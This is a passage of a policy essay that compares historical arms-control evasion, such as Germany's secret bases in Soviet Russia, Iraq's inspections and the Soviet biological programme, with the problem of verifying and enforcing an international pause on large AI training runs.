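Most of these developers are companies, whereas the Reichswehr was part of the German state, and the ministers who knew about its work in Russia protected it. A government that wanted a pause to succeed could investigate developers at home, so a company would be much more exposed than the army was. This advantage disappears if the government secretly backs the training run, or ignores it because it suspects a rival of doing the same.

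Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would hold American companies to an AI treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They see the same pattern in Germany's conduct under Versailles.

The comparison works poorly because Weimar Germany was a parliamentary democracy with independent courts and a fairly free press, yet its army cheated for a decade with the knowledge of several ministers. The case suggests a democracy can cheat too, at least when the limits are unpopular. Dodge and Hochberg do not mention the Soviet bases, which would have been better evidence for their claim that an AI treaty would be almost impossible to verify.

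### Would another country help?

Unlike the Soviet airfields of the 1920s, an AI cluster depends on a few foreign chip makers. Dodge and Hochberg accept that this gives the United States and its allies real power, and they cite estimates that this power will last five to ten years.

They also argue that nobody polices the supply strictly enough. Their evidence includes a Reuters review of more than 50 public tenders, which found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. (They note that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of their article.) But renting chips remotely was legal at the time, so the tenders are evidence of a gap in the rules more than of a failure to enforce them. The American rule of November 2026 closed much of that gap.

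Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to give up on AI treaties and deny chips to China and its allies. That policy would depend on the same leaky chip controls as a pause. A pause that China had joined might even be easier to enforce than their policy, because Chinese officials would also be responsible for checking Chinese buyers, though Dodge and Hochberg would not trust them to do so.

The Soviet government had no part in the Versailles settlement and little stake in it, but a pause could also give countries that might host forbidden training a reason to join. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, points out that the international nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. Members of a pause could similarly offer a country approved AI systems and withdraw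 them if it hosted forbidden training.

Such benefits would be less likely to win over a country already under heavy sanctions, which might want the sanctions lifted first. Sharing technology can also backfire. Dodge and Hochberg cite Atoms for Peace, a 1953 American plan to spread civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

### Could inspectors see the hosted work?

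A host country might refuse inspectors even if nobody on its soil was training a forbidden AI model. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why, using a model of two states in which one could arm in secret and the other monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions.

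If we leave out the discounting of future gains, the condition for deterring secret cheating is

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *L* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *L* is the value lost if the deal ends, *G* is the gain from success, and *c* is the cost of trying. Success also ends the deal, because the cheater then uses its new strength openly.

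Suppose the chance of success *p* is 10%, the gain *G* is 60, *L* is 10 and *c* is 1. Monitors then need at least a 44% chance of detecting an attempt. That minimum rises to 78% if the gain is 90, or to 76% if the gain stays at 60 but the chance of success is 15%. A technology that moves fast or promises a large advantage therefore needs closer monitoring, which usually reveals more secrets.

Coe and Vaynman find support for this in the arms talks between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, so the treaties needed no inspections. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed them. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, and the minister in charge of the navy feared inspectors would see the "bareness of the cupboard".

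A large AI cluster is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but its permitted and forbidden uses look alike from outside. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this kind of overlap between civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. One data centre might serve a foreign developer, local banks and the host's own intelligence service, and the host would have good reason to keep its intelligence work secret.

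The German case also exposes a gap in Coe and Vaynman's theory. Their model has only two states, so it leaves out the possibility of moving the work to a third. They assume that a state can make cheating certain to be detected by opening its whole territory to inspectors, and they cite British and French officials who thought the inspections in Germany had worked. But the French remarks date from 1921 and 1922, before the bases existed. By 1925, when the British were worrying about how they would manage without inspectors, German pilots were already flying at Lipetsk.

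*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies the theory to AI by imagining an agreement under which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance and let each other monitor it. The records that prove compliance could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A country that fears this will share less. The remaining doubt then gives the agreement's opponents in the other country a reason to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI tools can make this worse, because they extract more secrets from the same records.

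Daley's remedy is monitoring that confirms compliance, reveals as little else as possible, and lets the inspected party check what it has disclosed. Negotiators achieved something similar in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself, and the two sides settled on more limited inspections. At a Soviet missile plant, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Daley admits that nobody has yet shown that such filtering would work for AI clusters against a hostile state.

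Even very good monitoring leaves some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

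### When there was nothing to find

Iraq shows how badly things can go when a state cannot prove that it has stopped its weapons programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. In 1999 Davis wrote that the inspectors had no confidence that Iraq had given up the programme.

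Later searches established that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq kept obstructing inspectors because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. In 2002 they concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were still running, and the United States invaded the following year.

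In the 1920s the Allies did too little about real violations, whereas in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. A country that refused inspectors during a pause might be hosting a forbidden training run or protecting military secrets, and outsiders could easily mistake one for the other. The sister version of the draft AI treaty would permit force on credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Given the mistake over Iraq, a refusal to admit inspectors should not by itself count as such evidence.

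### Would anyone respond in time?

Dodge and Hochberg write that the parties to Versailles knew of Germany's violations but lacked the political will to punish them. This is a fair description of December 1926, though the Allies seem to have known very little about Lipetsk. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), the American research group where Dodge works, likewise argues that American governments are usually reluctant to act on violations because they want to protect the arms control process.

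Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, are more optimistic about what happens after a violation. The Soviet Union broke a 1972 treaty on missile defence by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty survived, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, two years before the Soviet violations were resolved. When the United Nations imposed sanctions on Iran for violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, no member left the treaty in response. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by letting the other parties restore sanctions if Iran broke its terms, a provision known as "snapback".

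These examples show that an agreement can survive cheating, but most responses were slow. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, 13 years before the nuclear deal. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The organisation that enforces the convention waited until 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, and Russia blocked action in the UN Security Council.

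Members of an AI pause would have much less time to respond to a secret training run than to secret rearmament. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". At the rate assumed earlier, 2,900 H100 chips need 100 days for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but 29,000 need only ten. If members discovered the run on its first day and argued for two months, they could still stop the slower one, but they would have to inspect and decide within days to stop the faster one.

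Daley therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens next. The consequences could start with closer inspections and escalate to suspending access to each other's markets. Monitoring during training, along with a quick way to challenge a suspicious run, would give the parties a chance to act before the model was finished.

For a hosted run, the developer's own government would ideally act first. It could order the company to stop and freeze its payments to the foreign provider, while chip makers could suspend deliveries to the host. Neither step would switch off chips the host already had. If the host took over the run and finished it, the host's government would have chosen to break with the members of the pause, which would justify much stronger sanctions.

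Nobody could be sure of recovering every copy of a finished model. As Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* notes, AI is software and can easily leak or be stolen over the internet. But serving a model to millions of people takes many chips, so members could limit its use by withholding chips and banning the developer from their markets. A heavy penalty might also deter the next developer.

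Wasil and colleagues warn that agencies that depend on other bodies for enforcement can become deadlocked. The risk is especially serious for AI, because the United States and China can both veto action in the Security Council. Penalties that each member can impose alone would avoid the deadlock.

### How much would a hidden run be worth?

Secret AI training during a pause would be more dangerous than Germany's secret rearmament in one respect, because a finished model is ready to use, whereas Germany still had to build an air force after Lipetsk.

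But the value of a hidden model depends on what everyone else is allowed to use. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, including those trained with far more compute than the new ceiling. If the best of these took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train, a hidden run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would need training methods 100 times as efficient to match it. That would take about 11 years if efficiency improved by 50% a year, or about four years if it tripled each year.

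A secret team could shorten this by training its model on the answers of existing ones. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly used Western models this way for R1, which reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. The method works better for catching up than for pulling ahead. A specialised model for hacking or biology could be dangerous without matching the best general models. Still, the runs that are easiest to hide would usually bring the smallest advantage, at least in the first years of a pause.

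Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of 100 nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden warheads matter less when each side already has 100. By the same reasoning, a pause that left strong models in use would be less vulnerable to a small hidden run than a ban on all advanced AI. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or more would be a greater threat to the pause, but it would need a very large cluster, which is much harder to hide.

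### Cheating without a host

The Soviet Union was able to hide its biological weapons programme within its own borders. Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its height, with perhaps another 15,000 at the defence ministry's own sites. Biopreparat had 52 sites, and civilian work rarely made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them.

Outsiders did get one strong warning in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin, by then the Russian president, admitted the truth 13 years later.

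Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of its institutes, defected in 1989. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Davis reports that Britain and the United States were still challenging Russia about the programme in 1993, and that no Westerners had been able to visit some of the military sites.

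The Soviet government could keep all this at home because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) notes that no biological weapons treaty yet has compulsory verification. Foreign hosting is expensive and makes the evader dependent on its host, so it makes most sense when inspections at home are intrusive, as they were in Weimar Germany. If a training pause had weak inspections, its members could cheat more cheaply in their own data centres, and rules for host states would do little to stop them.

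### Reasoning from one famous failure

Versailles is a tempting example because a world war followed. Other arms limits had quite different results:

| Limit | How it came about | Inspections | Hidden work abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German arms, from 1919 | Imposed | Until 1927, in Germany only | Yes | Real violations, little response |
| Large warships, 1922 to the mid-1930s | Agreed | None | Not needed to break the limits | Restrained building for over a decade |
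| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Agreed | None | Not needed by the Soviet Union | A huge programme stayed largely hidden until 1989 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 to 2019 | Agreed | Yes | Not the main problem | The two sides destroyed their missiles, but the treaty later collapsed |
| Iraqi weapons, from 1991 | Imposed | Yes, with obstruction | Not the main problem | War over programmes that had stopped |

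Five well-known cases cannot show how often arms limits fail. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. These figures suggest that good inspections are hard to negotiate, but they don't include violations, so they can't show how often limits fail either.

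It would be hard to calculate how often states cheat on arms control agreements, because the historical record is biased in both directions. People remember spectacular cheating better than decades of quiet compliance, which makes arms control look worse than it is. But programmes that nobody discovered are missing from the record. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad, the Soviet biological programme might have remained largely unknown for years longer.
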